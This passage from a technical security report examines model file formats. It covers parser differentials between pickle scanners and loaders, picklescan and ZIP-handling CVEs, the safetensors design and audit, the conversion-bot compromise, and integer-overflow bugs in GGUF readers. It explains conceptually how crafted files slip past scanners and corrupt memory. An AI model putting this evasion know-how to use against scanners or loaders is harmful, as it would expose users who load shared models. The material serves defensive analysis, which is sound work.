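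*mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* reports that none of the 58 flaws it tracks in the scanner is in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. This is weak evidence that they haven't been exploited, because a victim would be more likely to blame the model than the scanner that passed it.

A clean scan is therefore much weaker evidence than a warning about a function that runs system commands. For files that contain only weights, PyTorch's weights-only loader is the stronger defence. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, it refused all 85 MalHug files and all 57 PickleCloak files, but only 54 of the 3,000 harmless models.

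## When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scanner and a loader both parse the same format. If they read a file's bytes differently, the scanner checks something other than what the loader will run. Even a scanner with a complete list of dangerous names is vulnerable to this mismatch, called a parser differential.

A scanner agrees with the loader only if it finds the same pickle streams as the framework, as Qin and colleagues point out, and then reads each stream's instructions the same way. Researchers have found disagreements at both steps.

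### Three official readers and no specification

Pickle has no official specification, so the format is defined by what Python's own modules do. Three of them read it: `pickle` and `_pickle`, the Python and C versions of the loader, and the disassembler `pickletools`. Applegate and Kellas (2026) report in *PICKLEFUZZER* that every public pickle scanner they know of relies on `pickletools`. These scanners therefore parse a file with different code than the victim's computer uses to load it.

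When two modules disagree, nobody can look up which is right, so Justin Applegate of Brigham Young University and Andreas Kellas of Columbia University, who also led the PickleBall study, compared the modules with one another. They presented the work at the LangSec workshop in May 2026. Their tool, PickleFuzzer, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds many generated inputs to other programs and records what goes wrong.

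The fuzzer needed a grammar to generate valid pickles. The researchers had no specification to copy one from, so they read the source code of all three modules and sorted the opcodes by the form of their arguments. Each test file contains up to 20 random opcodes with random valid arguments, followed by STOP. PickleFuzzer also varies the text encoding and a supply of extra data held outside the file, both of which a program can set when it loads a pickle.

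PickleFuzzer runs each test file through all three modules. It replaces the step that imports functions, so every import returns a harmless dummy object, and the same name always returns the same dummy. It then looks for error discrepancies, where one module reports an error on a file that another accepts, and storage discrepancies, where the two loading modules finish with different contents in the memo or the stack.

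The storage comparison leaves out `pickletools`, which executes nothing and so has no contents to compare. PickleFuzzer can therefore detect that `pickletools` rejects a file that loads normally, but it would not detect a case where `pickletools` raises no error and reads a different function name from the one the loader imports.

### Fourteen disagreements

The main run lasted 168 hours. It produced more than 42 million files that caused error discrepancies and about 1,500 that caused storage discrepancies, which the researchers reduced to 13 distinct disagreements. All 13 appeared within the first six minutes. A second, 12-hour run allowed much larger numbers and data fields of up to 6 gigabytes, and it produced one more disagreement within ten minutes.

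In nine of the 14 cases, the C module differed from the other two. In four, `pickletools` was the exception, and in one it was the Python module. The C and Python modules, which load files, therefore disagreed in ten cases. Thirteen of the 14 cases were error discrepancies.

A researcher who had not seen these results spent about 60 hours reading the modules' code and also found 14 disagreements. Ten were the same, so the two methods together found 18. Of the four that PickleFuzzer missed, two need very large numbers to trigger them, and the other two need an exact relation between one field and the size of the file. Fuzzing cannot prove that the modules agree, and Applegate and Kellas acknowledge that PickleFuzzer may be finding only shallow bugs, since a week of running found nothing that the first six minutes had not.

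The files that triggered the disagreements had one to five opcodes, with an average of 2.4. Pickle's instruction syntax is simple by the standards of the Chomsky hierarchy, yet three parsers from the same project disagreed about files this short. The missing definition seems to explain this better than the complexity of the language does.

Applegate and Kellas judged four disagreements critical. In each, `pickletools` reports an error on a file that at least one of the loading modules accepts, so a scanner can fail on a file that still loads.

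| What the modules disagreed about | Module that differed | Status when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The number base of some integers | `pickletools` | Fixed |
| A zero byte inside an argument that ends at a line break | `_pickle` | Open |
| The text encoding of some strings | `pickletools` | Fixed |
| Storing an object in a memo slot that is already in use | `pickletools` | Fixed |

The second row resembles the zero-byte flaw in X.509 certificates.

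The researchers confirmed the danger with a file that used the number-base disagreement. The file called a function on picklescan's denylist, but picklescan's summary showed no alert. Liu and colleagues had already used scanner errors in this way, and Applegate and Kellas cite malicious models on Hugging Face that did the same.

They reported all the disagreements to the Python Software Foundation and the security problems to huntr, a bug bounty platform, which paid them $750. By the time of publication, Python's developers had fixed six of the 14 and left three unchanged, and five were still open. Because there was no specification, it was often unclear which module should change, and the maintainers did not think some of the extra checks were worth adding.

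### Cisco's tests of the scanners themselves

Cisco, which sells a model scanner, describes its own similarly named tool, pickle-fuzzer, in *Breaking the Jar*. It tests whether strange input breaks a scanner, while PickleFuzzer compares parsers with one another. The tool keeps its own copy of the stack and memo. At each step, it lists the opcodes that would be valid, picks one at random and sometimes alters its argument. The resulting files are valid enough to reach deep into a scanner's code and odd enough to break it. They are longer than PickleFuzzer's, with 60 to 300 opcodes by default, and Cisco's *Pickle Fuzzer* puts the speed at about 10,000 files a second on one processor core.

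Cisco first tested its own scanner and quickly found files that made it crash or stop early. ModelScan, Fickling and picklescan had similar faults, of two kinds. The scanners looked up memo slots without checking that the slots held anything, and they failed when the memo supplied an unexpected type of object where an import needed a name. When Cisco uploaded one sample of each kind to Hugging Face, some of the site's scanners stayed "Queued" indefinitely, though ClamAV marked the files as suspicious.

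Separately written tools again made the same mistakes. Fickling 0.1.5 and picklescan 0.0.32 contain fixes. Cisco says two of the three teams it contacted were responsive, and it lists no fix for ModelScan.

### Where picklescan and PyTorch disagreed

Several of picklescan's CVEs arose because picklescan and PyTorch parse the file around the pickle instructions differently. The table leaves out flaws caused by names missing from picklescan's blocklist.

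| Disagreement | Entry | picklescan | PyTorch | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File type | CVE-2025-1889 | Looked for pickles in an archive by file extension | Could load a pickle with any extension | 0.0.22 |
| File type | CVE-2025-10155 | Let the extension decide how to read the file | Identified the file by its contents | 0.0.31 |
| Archive structure | CVE-2025-1944 | Stopped if an archive gave one file two different names | Accepted the archive | 0.0.23 |
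| Archive structure | CVE-2025-1945 | Missed files if certain header flags had changed | Loaded the files | 0.0.23 |
| Where the data starts | CVE-2026-53875 | Searched the instructions for a marker number | Executed the instructions to get the number | 1.0.3 |
| What to do after an error | CVE-2025-10156 | Gave up if a checksum was wrong | Did not check it | 0.0.31 |

GitLab and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describe the two file-type flaws, in which the scanner trusted a label that the attacker writes. PyTorch did not rely on that label, so the attacker could change it and the file would still load.

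Archive flaws are harder to avoid because ZIP records some facts twice. Each file inside has its own header, and a directory at the end of the archive lists all the files again. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains that ZIP dates from 1989, when a large archive might span several disks, and that its designers let programs update an archive by adding records at the end without rewriting the rest. The specification doesn't make clear what a program should do when the records conflict. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages and found 14 types of ambiguity. Almost every pair of parsers disagreed on at least one.

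Severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. OSV rates the flaw in *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) 6.5 out of 10 and the one in *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) 9.8, although both let a malicious archive get past picklescan and still load in PyTorch.

A file in PyTorch's older, non-ZIP format begins with a fixed marker number that identifies the format, stored in its own small pickle. According to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), picklescan looked for the number written directly among the pickle's instructions, whereas PyTorch unpickled it and used the result. The number can therefore come from a function call, and a scanner cannot find the result without executing the code it is meant to avoid executing. A scanner could instead reject any file whose marker is not written out directly.

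In the checksum case, picklescan read archives with Python's standard ZIP module, which raises an error when a checksum does not match. PyTorch's developers build their ZIP reader with that check turned off. A malicious file with a bad checksum therefore ended picklescan's scan without a finding, but PyTorch could still load it. JFrog reported this flaw and the extension flaw on 29 June 2025, and picklescan's maintainer fixed both on 2 September.

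The scanner and the loader can also disagree about the instructions themselves, as with the counting error in both picklescan and ModelScan. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's online pickle scanners had the same error.

### Three remedies and their costs

A scanner that parses files with the loader's own code cannot parse them differently from that loader. Android's developers did this for app packages, and DITTO does it for models by using the framework to find the pickle stream. Restricted loaders such as PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, enforce their policy during loading, so they don't rely on an earlier scan that could have misread the file.

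A hub cannot always scan a file with the loader that will open it, because it doesn't know which program that will be. Python's two loading modules disagree, frameworks differ, and PyTorch changes between versions. Scanning with one loader reveals little about how the others would read the file, and repeating the scan for every version in use would take a lot of computation. The scanner would also have the loader's bugs, so a hub would need to isolate it from the rest of its systems.

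Another remedy, which JFrog recommends to organizations, is to remove a model at once if its scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped files that exploited CVE-2025-1944, CVE-2025-10155 and CVE-2025-10156, since picklescan reported an error for each. It would not have helped with CVE-2025-1889, where picklescan missed the hidden pickle and reported no error.

Sonatype, whose researcher discovered CVE-2025-1944, recommended the opposite, a more tolerant ZIP parser that would log a warning and continue, to avoid blocking harmless files with small faults. However, a tolerant scanner is only safe if it repairs a damaged archive the way PyTorch does, and separately written programs seldom recover from errors in the same way. LangSec's criticism of liberal acceptance applies here, and it is safer for a scanner to reject damaged archives.

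Refusing every file that a scanner can't judge can block many harmless ones. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on 145 artificial pickle and PyTorch specimens, of which 70 were malicious, 65 harmless and 10 deliberately damaged. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67, and all 67 verdicts were correct. It gave no verdict on 48 malicious, 20 harmless and all 10 damaged specimens. Refusing these as well as the files it flagged would have stopped all 70 malicious specimens, but also blocked 20 of the 65 harmless ones (31%).

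The researchers also ran a second scanner, Promptfoo's open-source ModelAudit, on the files where ModelScan failed. It flagged all 48 malicious specimens but also all 20 harmless ones, which is the same result as refusing every file. ModelAudit used alone would have flagged 60 of the 65 harmless specimens, so ModelScan with strict refusal did better in this test. The share of harmless files that ModelScan cannot read may differ on a real hub, because the specimens were built to test scanners and do not represent ordinary uploads. In the DITTO study, which used files from real repositories, ModelScan failed on a fifth of them.

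Rejecting only files with ambiguous structure blocks far fewer legitimate files than rejecting every file that a particular tool fails to process. PyPI faced a similar problem in 2025, when researchers found that the installer uv unpacked ZIP-based packages differently from installers that use Python's standard ZIP module. PyPI now rejects archives with duplicate file names, conflicting records or extra data at the end. Before the change, it checked the most downloaded projects and found no problems in 13,460 of the 13,468 that publish packages in this format. PyPI also gave publishers six months of warnings before it began rejecting packages whose contents did not match their file list.

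A model hub could apply the same rule to PyTorch archives. The rule might also disrupt few uploads, since PyTorch's own saving function writes most of these archives, but a hub would need to count the exceptions first, as PyPI did. The rule would settle what an archive contains, but the scanner and the loader could still read the pickle inside it differently.

The most thorough remedy is a format simple enough that someone can prove its parsers agree. Hugo O'Connor designed CBCL, a language for messages between AI agents, which was featured at the same LangSec workshop as Applegate and Kellas's PickleFuzzer. O'Connor kept CBCL within the deterministic context-free class, checked its safety rules with the proof assistant Lean and generated a verified parser.

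Pickle would need a written specification before anyone could try to prove that a scanner and a loader read every file the same way. Even then, the proof would cover only how they read the instructions, because the functions that a pickle calls lie outside the format. A new format avoids that difficulty, but developers have to rewrite their tools and publishers have to convert their files. A simple format can still be read in different ways if it uses JSON, as safetensors does, because JSON parsers disagree on some inputs.

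## How safetensors stores tensors and what it leaves out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 so people could share weights without pickle. A safetensors file contains the name, type and shape of each tensor, followed by the tensors' values. It has no instructions for rebuilding objects and no way to name a function, so the loader builds the tensors using only its own code. Publishers therefore have to keep nearly everything else about a model in other files.

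### The layout of a file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the reference library, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, N, as a whole number with its least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the header, which is JSON text. The rest of the file, called the byte buffer, holds the raw numbers.

The header has one entry for each tensor, with its name, type, shape and the offsets in the byte buffer where its data begins and ends. An optional entry called `__metadata__` can hold notes, such as the name of the framework that produced the file, but every value in it must be text.

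Suppose a tensor called w has two rows and two columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers, with 0 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 3 in the second. Its header is:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This text takes up 57 bytes. The library pads the header with seven spaces to 64 bytes so that the numbers start at a multiple of eight, where a processor can read them efficiently. The four numbers take up four bytes each, so the whole file is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes.

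| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header length, 64, in hexadecimal |
| 8–64 | The JSON text | The tensor's name, type, shape and offsets |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72–75 | 00 00 00 00 | 0 |
| 76–79 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 80–83 | 00 00 00 40 | 2 |
| 84–87 | 00 00 40 40 | 3 |

The offsets count from the start of the byte buffer, so the loader adds 72 to find a position in the file. With rows, columns and bytes numbered from zero, the number in row i and column j starts at byte 72 + 4(2i + j). Safetensors always stores a tensor row by row without gaps, so it doesn't need the step sizes that PyTorch records. It also doesn't need the three imports and two calls in the pickle for the small PyTorch tensor.

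The header gives every tensor's position, so a program can read one tensor without reading the others. This helps when several processors each need part of a large model. Hugging Face reports that loading the language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors, down from 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch weights.

### What the loader checks

The table lists the checks in *tensor.rs*, the source code of Hugging Face's reference reader (version 0.7.0), and applies them to the example.

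| Check | In the example | Why a program can always decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The file has at least 8 bytes | 88 is enough | It compares two numbers |
| The header length is at most 100,000,000 | 64 is within the limit | It compares two numbers |
| The header ends within the file | 8 + 64 = 72, which is less than 88 | It adds two numbers and compares the result with a third |
| The header is valid UTF-8, a standard encoding of text | It is | One pass through a limited number of bytes settles it |
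| The header is JSON with the required fields and a known type | F32 is one of 20 types | A machine with one stack can parse JSON, and the list of types is finite |
| The first tensor begins at 0, and each later one begins where the previous one ended | w begins at 0 | The reader sorts a finite list and compares neighbours |
| Each tensor's size equals its shape times its type | 2 × 2 × 32 bits = 16 bytes | It multiplies a finite list of numbers |
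| The last tensor ends where the file ends | 72 + 16 = 88 | It adds and compares |

Together, the last three checks rule out gaps, overlaps and surplus bytes. If tensor i begins at bᵢ and ends at eᵢ, the reader requires b₁ = 0, bᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ for every later tensor, and 8 + N + eₙ = the length of the file, where n is the last tensor. The tensors therefore never need more memory than the file occupies on disk. Hugging Face contrasts this with NumPy's compressed archives, in which a small file can expand to an enormous size.

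The reader also checks each multiplication for overflow, in which a result too large for the number format wraps around to a smaller value. Without this check, a false shape could appear to match a small amount of data.

None of the checks depends on what code would do, so Rice's theorem does not apply. The length field puts safetensors outside the context-free languages, but the reader only has to count and compare to handle it. Unlike pickle's machine, the reader also follows LangSec's rule of full recognition, because it completes every check before it gives the calling program any tensor.

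The checks don't cover the tensors' values. A file can contain infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), so a program that uses the weights must handle them. The checks also don't verify that the tensors belong to the model the publisher describes.

Two parts of the format remain loosely defined. The documentation requires a header to begin with an opening brace, but the code for that check is disabled in version 0.7.0, so the reader accepts some files that are invalid under the documentation. The unusual forms of JSON that are acceptable also depend on the JSON library Hugging Face's reader uses, and Hugging Face warns that this may change. As with pickle, a program's behaviour partly defines the format, although in safetensors this affects only the details of the header's text.

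### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to review the library in a joint effort with Hugging Face and the image-model company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent a week on the review in March 2023 and made ten findings, none of high severity. Trail of Bits reviewed Hugging Face's fixes a month later.

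| Finding | Severity | Outcome by April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The reader did not compare the offsets with the length of the data | Medium | The reader rejects surplus data |
| The calculation of a tensor's size could overflow | Medium | The reader checks for overflow |
| The library had too few tests of malicious input | Medium | Hugging Face added tests and checks |
| The library did not check a request for part of a tensor against the tensor's shape | Low | The library checks it |
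| Unclear JSON rules could lead parsers to disagree | Low | Hugging Face improved the documentation |
| The Python package did not fix the versions of other packages it used | Low | Hugging Face specified versions |
| The reader accepted tensors with no elements | Informational | No change, because PyTorch produces such tensors |
| Malformed notes could crash the writer | Informational | Hugging Face removed the unchecked step |
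| The reader accepted infinity and NaN | Informational | Hugging Face documented this |
| The conversion tool could run code from a PyTorch file | Undetermined | Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step |

The first finding was a flaw that allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Because the reader ignored extra data after the last tensor, an attacker could append a second model in another format. One program would load the safetensors model and another would load the appended one, so a check of the safetensors model would not cover the appended one. The auditors built working examples that were also valid Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords files (TFRecords is a TensorFlow data format). They published the examples inside their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

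Safetensors files begin with a length, whereas many formats begin with a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format. The header length can therefore match another format's signature, although the limit on header size rules out many of these matches. Rejecting surplus data does not prevent polyglots made this way, so the documentation is wrong to say that the ban on gaps prevents polyglots.

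The JSON finding is a parser differential of the kind described earlier. The JSON standard does not specify how a program should handle duplicate names. According to Dahlgren and colleagues, the reference reader's JSON library rejects a file that contains them, Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. An independent Python reader for safetensors already accepted files with duplicates. Two programs could therefore load different tensors from the same file. JSON parsers have also disagreed about large numbers and some ways of writing characters.

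Hugging Face's documentation now forbids duplicate names but adds that "Not all parsers may respect this". The auditors had recommended going further and replacing JSON with a simple binary header that a tool could describe completely and turn into parsers for any programming language. They also recommended adding a signature and a version number. The format as currently documented has none of these.

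Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, but three of those were addressed with a warning or better documentation, without changing what the software did. Even so, the findings were much less serious than pickle's problems. The audit's sponsors reported in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that it had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The library is written in Rust, which by default stops a program that tries to read beyond the end of its data, so the faulty offsets would usually have caused a crash. The sponsors acknowledged that an audit cannot prove that no flaws remain.

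### Flaws reported since the audit

Published records show few problems in the library itself. Snyk's *safetensors* lists no known security issues in the Python package. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests* includes a later report of a crash when the calling program requests an out-of-range part of a tensor. The bug resembles one of the audit's findings, but a malicious file alone would not trigger it because the calling program normally chooses which part to read.

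The more serious recent flaws are in software that uses safetensors files. Publishers often split a large model into several files, called shards, and add a JSON index that records which shard holds each tensor. Hugging Face's Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, used the file paths in this index without checking them. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045* (2026), an attacker could write an index that made the library read safetensors files outside the model's folder. The flaw, CVE-2026-65920, has a severity of 4.3 out of 10 and affects versions before 0.39.1. Every shard could pass the safetensors reader's checks, because the fault was in the index and the code that read it.

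### What the format cannot hold

In Hugging Face's comparison of safetensors with nine other formats, safetensors meets every criterion except flexibility, which means that a file can carry custom code and a user can run it without supplying more. A safetensors file cannot store Python objects, layer code or functions that run during training.

The architecture usually comes from a configuration file, typically `config.json`, together with the user's library or Python code in the same repository. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, explains that Hugging Face's main libraries handle configuration files safely because they accept only simple JSON values and pass them to a fixed set of classes. Some other libraries let the configuration name the code to run, which brings back the danger that safetensors removed.

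Training state is harder to store in safetensors than weights are. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, keeps its own tensors, and a safetensors file can hold them. But resuming training also requires counters, schedules and other Python objects, which a programmer would have to convert into tensors and text. Pickle can save them without this conversion.

Safetensors also can't record that two names refer to the same numbers, because it forbids overlaps. Language models often use one table for both input and output words, and PyTorch can store that table once under two names. In safetensors, a publisher must either store the table twice or leave out one name and rely on the loading library to restore the link. But the strict size rule prevents the accident described earlier, in which PyTorch saves a whole tensor along with a small view of it.

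The `__metadata__` entry is the one place in the format for extra information. Its values must be text, so developers who need lists or nested settings write them as text in a second notation, which the loading program must then parse. Unit 42 found that FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, stored model settings in `__metadata__` and passed them to a function that could call any Python function by name. FlexTok's developers have since added a list of permitted classes.

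*CryptoTensors*, a proposal for distributing encrypted models, stores encryption details, a digital signature and access policies in the same entry. The policies are short programs in Rego, a language for writing access rules, and the CryptoTensors loader evaluates some of them before it opens the model. An ordinary safetensors reader treats all of this as text and executes none of it. The format remains data-only, but another program can still interpret the text as instructions.

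### The conversion service

Many models were already stored in pickle-based formats, so Hugging Face built a tool to convert them. The tool loaded a model's PyTorch weights, saved them as safetensors and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. From March 2023, the pull requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

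A program has to load a pickle file before it can convert the file to safetensors. In 2023, the auditors warned that the conversion script used `torch.load` without restrictions, and recommended turning on the weights-only option or removing the script. They did not know whether the hub ran the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, which can help someone who runs the script on their own computer but do not protect an automatic service.

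In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that the hosted service loaded files in the same unrestricted way, so a malicious model submitted for conversion could run code inside it. The isolated environment where that code would run also held the official account's access token. An attacker could have used the token to propose changes to any repository on the hub from an account that owners trusted.

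HiddenLayer's tests on a similar service of its own suggested that an attacker could also stay in the environment after the first conversion and alter models that other people submitted later. The attacker could also have stolen the access tokens of anyone who converted a private model. The researchers ran their code on the live service but did not take the service's token.

The account had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Microsoft and Google had both accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with an accepted change had about 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. It reported no sign of tampering in a popular Google model it examined, and said it had published the research so that people could find any compromised models.

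An altered model would still have passed all of safetensors' checks. Conversion protects people who later load the converted file, but the converter still has to open the original, which may be dangerous. Conversion is safer with the weights-only loader, in an environment that holds no valuable credentials and is recreated for each model.

### Who has adopted safetensors, and why

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the change from pickle. It covers 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predate safetensors and were still receiving updates in 2024. Of the 4,889 changes to model files, 418 added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those came from accepting the conversion tool's pull requests. Of the repositories that used the tool, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch files.

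Across 35,094 repositories, owners had accepted only 13.9% of the tool's pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that many developers did not trust the tool or the format. Inattention could also explain much of the result, since the person who requested a conversion was often not the owner. Only 27 pull requests had two or more comments from human developers, so there is little direct evidence of the owners' reasons.

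In those discussions, developers mainly wanted to know whether the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files, worse results or models that would not load after conversion. Casey and colleagues worry that the format itself may alter a model's weights, but this seems unlikely because safetensors stores them as raw bytes. Mistakes in the conversion or loading code are a more probable cause. Hugging Face's developers noted in one discussion that safetensors and PyTorch handle shared weights differently.

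The researchers also read 418 posts, pull requests and discussions on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many developers knew about the danger of pickle, but others were more interested in speed. One wrote that the point of safetensors was "not so much in the 'precaution'" but in much faster loading. EleutherAI says safetensors files load around 100 times faster on a CPU. Speed probably helped the format spread, since users notice it every time they load a model.

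In March 2025, popular repositories that contained pickle models still had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also contained safetensors files. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the danger, since Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library chooses the safetensors file when both are available. But older software, or a program that requests the PyTorch file by name, can still load the pickle. For 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, pickle was the only format available.

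Newer repositories seem to rely on pickle much less, as the figure of 9.3% from Qin and colleagues suggests. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) calls safetensors the default format on its hub. It also announced the transfer of the project's trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Hugging Face said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself might use safetensors to save models.

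## GGUF files, their parser bugs and their chat templates

GGUF puts the whole model into one file, whereas Safetensors leaves nearly everything except the tensors to other files. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. Ollama and LM Studio, two other popular programs for running models locally, also read it. GGUF has no instruction for importing or calling a function, but the programs that read it have had a long series of memory errors, and most GGUF files include a chat template, which is itself a program.

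### The layout of a file

The GGUF specification, *gguf.md*, takes its name from ggml, the tensor library inside llama.cpp. GGUF's designers wanted a single file to hold all the information a program needs to load a model. The project's earlier formats stored a model's settings as a plain list of values, so adding a setting could break existing readers. GGUF stores these settings as metadata and gives each one a name and a type.

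The table shows a GGUF file with one metadata entry and the small tensor w from the safetensors example. A real model needs many more metadata entries.

| Bytes | Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Identifier | The letters GGUF |
| 4–7 | Version of the format | 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors | 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries | 1 |
| 24–51 | Entry's name, as a length and then text | 20, general.architecture |
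| 52–55 | Type of the entry's value | 8, which means text |
| 56–68 | Entry's value, as a length and then text | 5, llama |
| 69–77 | Tensor's name, as a length and then text | 1, w |
| 78–81 | Number of dimensions | 2 |
| 82–97 | Size of each dimension | 2 and 2 |
| 98–101 | Type of the tensor's numbers | 0, which means 32-bit floating point |
| 102–109 | Where the tensor begins in the data | 0 |
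| 110–127 | Padding | Zeros |
| 128–143 | The tensor's numbers | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |

The data starts at byte 128 because GGUF aligns tensors to multiples of 32 bytes unless the metadata specifies another alignment. A parser therefore has to read all the metadata before it can locate the tensor data. Each field's position depends on every length before it, so one false length shifts where the parser looks for everything that follows.

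Each metadata value has one of 13 types, including integers, strings and arrays. An array consists of a type, a count and that many elements, which can themselves be arrays. A tokenizer's vocabulary, for example, is a long array of short strings. The specification limits a tensor to a 64-byte name and four dimensions, but the declared length of a string or array can be any number that fits in 64 bits.

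GGUF is not difficult to parse in LangSec's terms. Its length fields put it outside the context-free languages, as they do safetensors, and its nested arrays require a stack, but a parser can check the whole structure by counting. GGUF also has the identifier and version number that safetensors lacks, and it avoids JSON and the disagreements between JSON parsers. The byte order of its numbers is ambiguous. The specification allows both orders, provides no way to tell which one a file uses, and advises readers to assume that the least significant byte comes first.

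### How a false count leads to a small buffer

Before a GGUF reader loads an array, it reserves memory for it. It calculates the amount by multiplying the number of elements, which the file supplies, by the size of each element. The processor stores the result in a fixed number of bits. GGUF readers use 64 bits, but 8 bits, which can hold the numbers 0 to 255, are enough to show the problem. When a result is too large for 8 bits, the processor keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256.

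Suppose a file declares 65 elements of 4 bytes each. They need 260 bytes, but an 8-bit product wraps around to 260 − 256 = 4. The reader reserves 4 bytes and then starts copying 65 elements. Only the first fits, and the rest overwrite memory that the program uses for something else.

Multiplication is not the only step that can overflow. Each of the following calculations has led to a CVE in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, in its 64-bit form:

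| Calculation | True result | 8-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of elements times their size | 65 × 4 = 260 | 4 |
| Length of a text plus one extra byte | 255 + 1 = 256 | 0 |
| Product of a tensor's dimensions | 16 × 16 = 256 | 0 |
| Size rounded up to a multiple of 32 | 250 becomes 256 | 0 |

With 64 bits, the limit is about 18 billion gigabytes. No real model comes near it, so in practice only a false number in the file causes the overflow.

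A reader can prevent the first error by dividing before it multiplies. With 8-bit arithmetic and 4-byte elements, the largest safe count is 63 (255 ÷ 4, rounded down), so the reader should reject 65. It can also compare the count with the number of bytes left in the file. If 1,000 bytes remain, they can hold at most 250 such elements.

### The first reports, in early 2024

Early versions of the reader made almost none of these checks. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, written for the data company Databricks, describes five overflows that a crafted file could cause because the reader did not check the file's count of metadata entries, its count of tensors, the length of each string, the number of elements in an array or the number of strings in an array. The reader also used a type number from the file to look up a size in a table, without checking that the table had such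 an entry. Databricks contacted the developers on 23 January 2024, and they merged fixes for all six problems on 29 January.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, found the same weakness. Its *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) covers the unchecked tensor count, and its *CVE-2024-21825* covers arrays of strings. Talos rated both 8.8 out of 10 for severity, because a crafted file could run code on the computer that loaded it. Archibald's list includes both bugs, so some of the two groups' CVE numbers probably refer to the same bugs.

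The records also differ on which versions were safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-21836* (2024) lists versions from before 9 January 2024 as affected by the tensor-count flaw, but the Databricks fix for what seems to be the same flaw came almost three weeks later. Someone with a version from mid-January could wrongly conclude from the INCIBE record that it was safe.

Because ggml is a library, its flaws also affected other software. Archibald names two Python packages, llm and ctransformers, that passed GGUF files to the same vulnerable code. Ollama had a separate flaw that year, CVE-2024-39720, which let a malformed GGUF file crash the server and was fixed in version 0.1.46.

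### Later flaws and incomplete repairs

The table lists later flaws in llama.cpp that a model file can trigger. The letter b followed by a number identifies a build of the program.

| CVE | Published | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-41130 | 2024 | The reader did not notice that a request for memory had failed | b3427 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | A size calculation overflowed in the main loading function | A July 2025 update |
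| CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | Another calculation overflowed in the same function | b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | The calculation of a tensor's size in bytes overflowed | b7824 |
| CVE-2026-52131 | September 2026 | A file could trip an internal check that stops the program | After b5693 |
| CVE-2025-71439 | October 2026 | The vocabulary loader read beyond the end of its data | b5649 |
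| CVE-2026-116816 | October 2026 | The loader used a negative number from the vocabulary as a position in memory | b10261 |
| CVE-2026-116840 | October 2026 | Rounding a huge size up gave zero | b11275 |
| CVE-2026-116829 | October 2026 | The product of a tensor's dimensions wrapped to zero | b11301 |

Three of these flaws are closely related. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an overflow in the function that loads GGUF files. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* explains that the developers' repair missed part of the same function, where an attacker could still write more than 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. In October 2026, vuln.today's *Llama Cpp* added CVE-2026-116840, which defeats the size check from the first repair. If a tensor's declared size is close to the 64-bit limit, rounding it up for alignment gives zero, and the parser accepts a file with too little data.

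Each fix corrected one calculation and left others that depended on the same untrusted numbers. The scanners' denylists failed in a similar way, but GGUF developers can solve the problem completely by computing every size with overflow checks and comparing the total with the length of the file, as the safetensors reader does. A GGUF reader performs more of these calculations because a file can set its own alignment and use dozens of number types, but the set of calculations is fixed.

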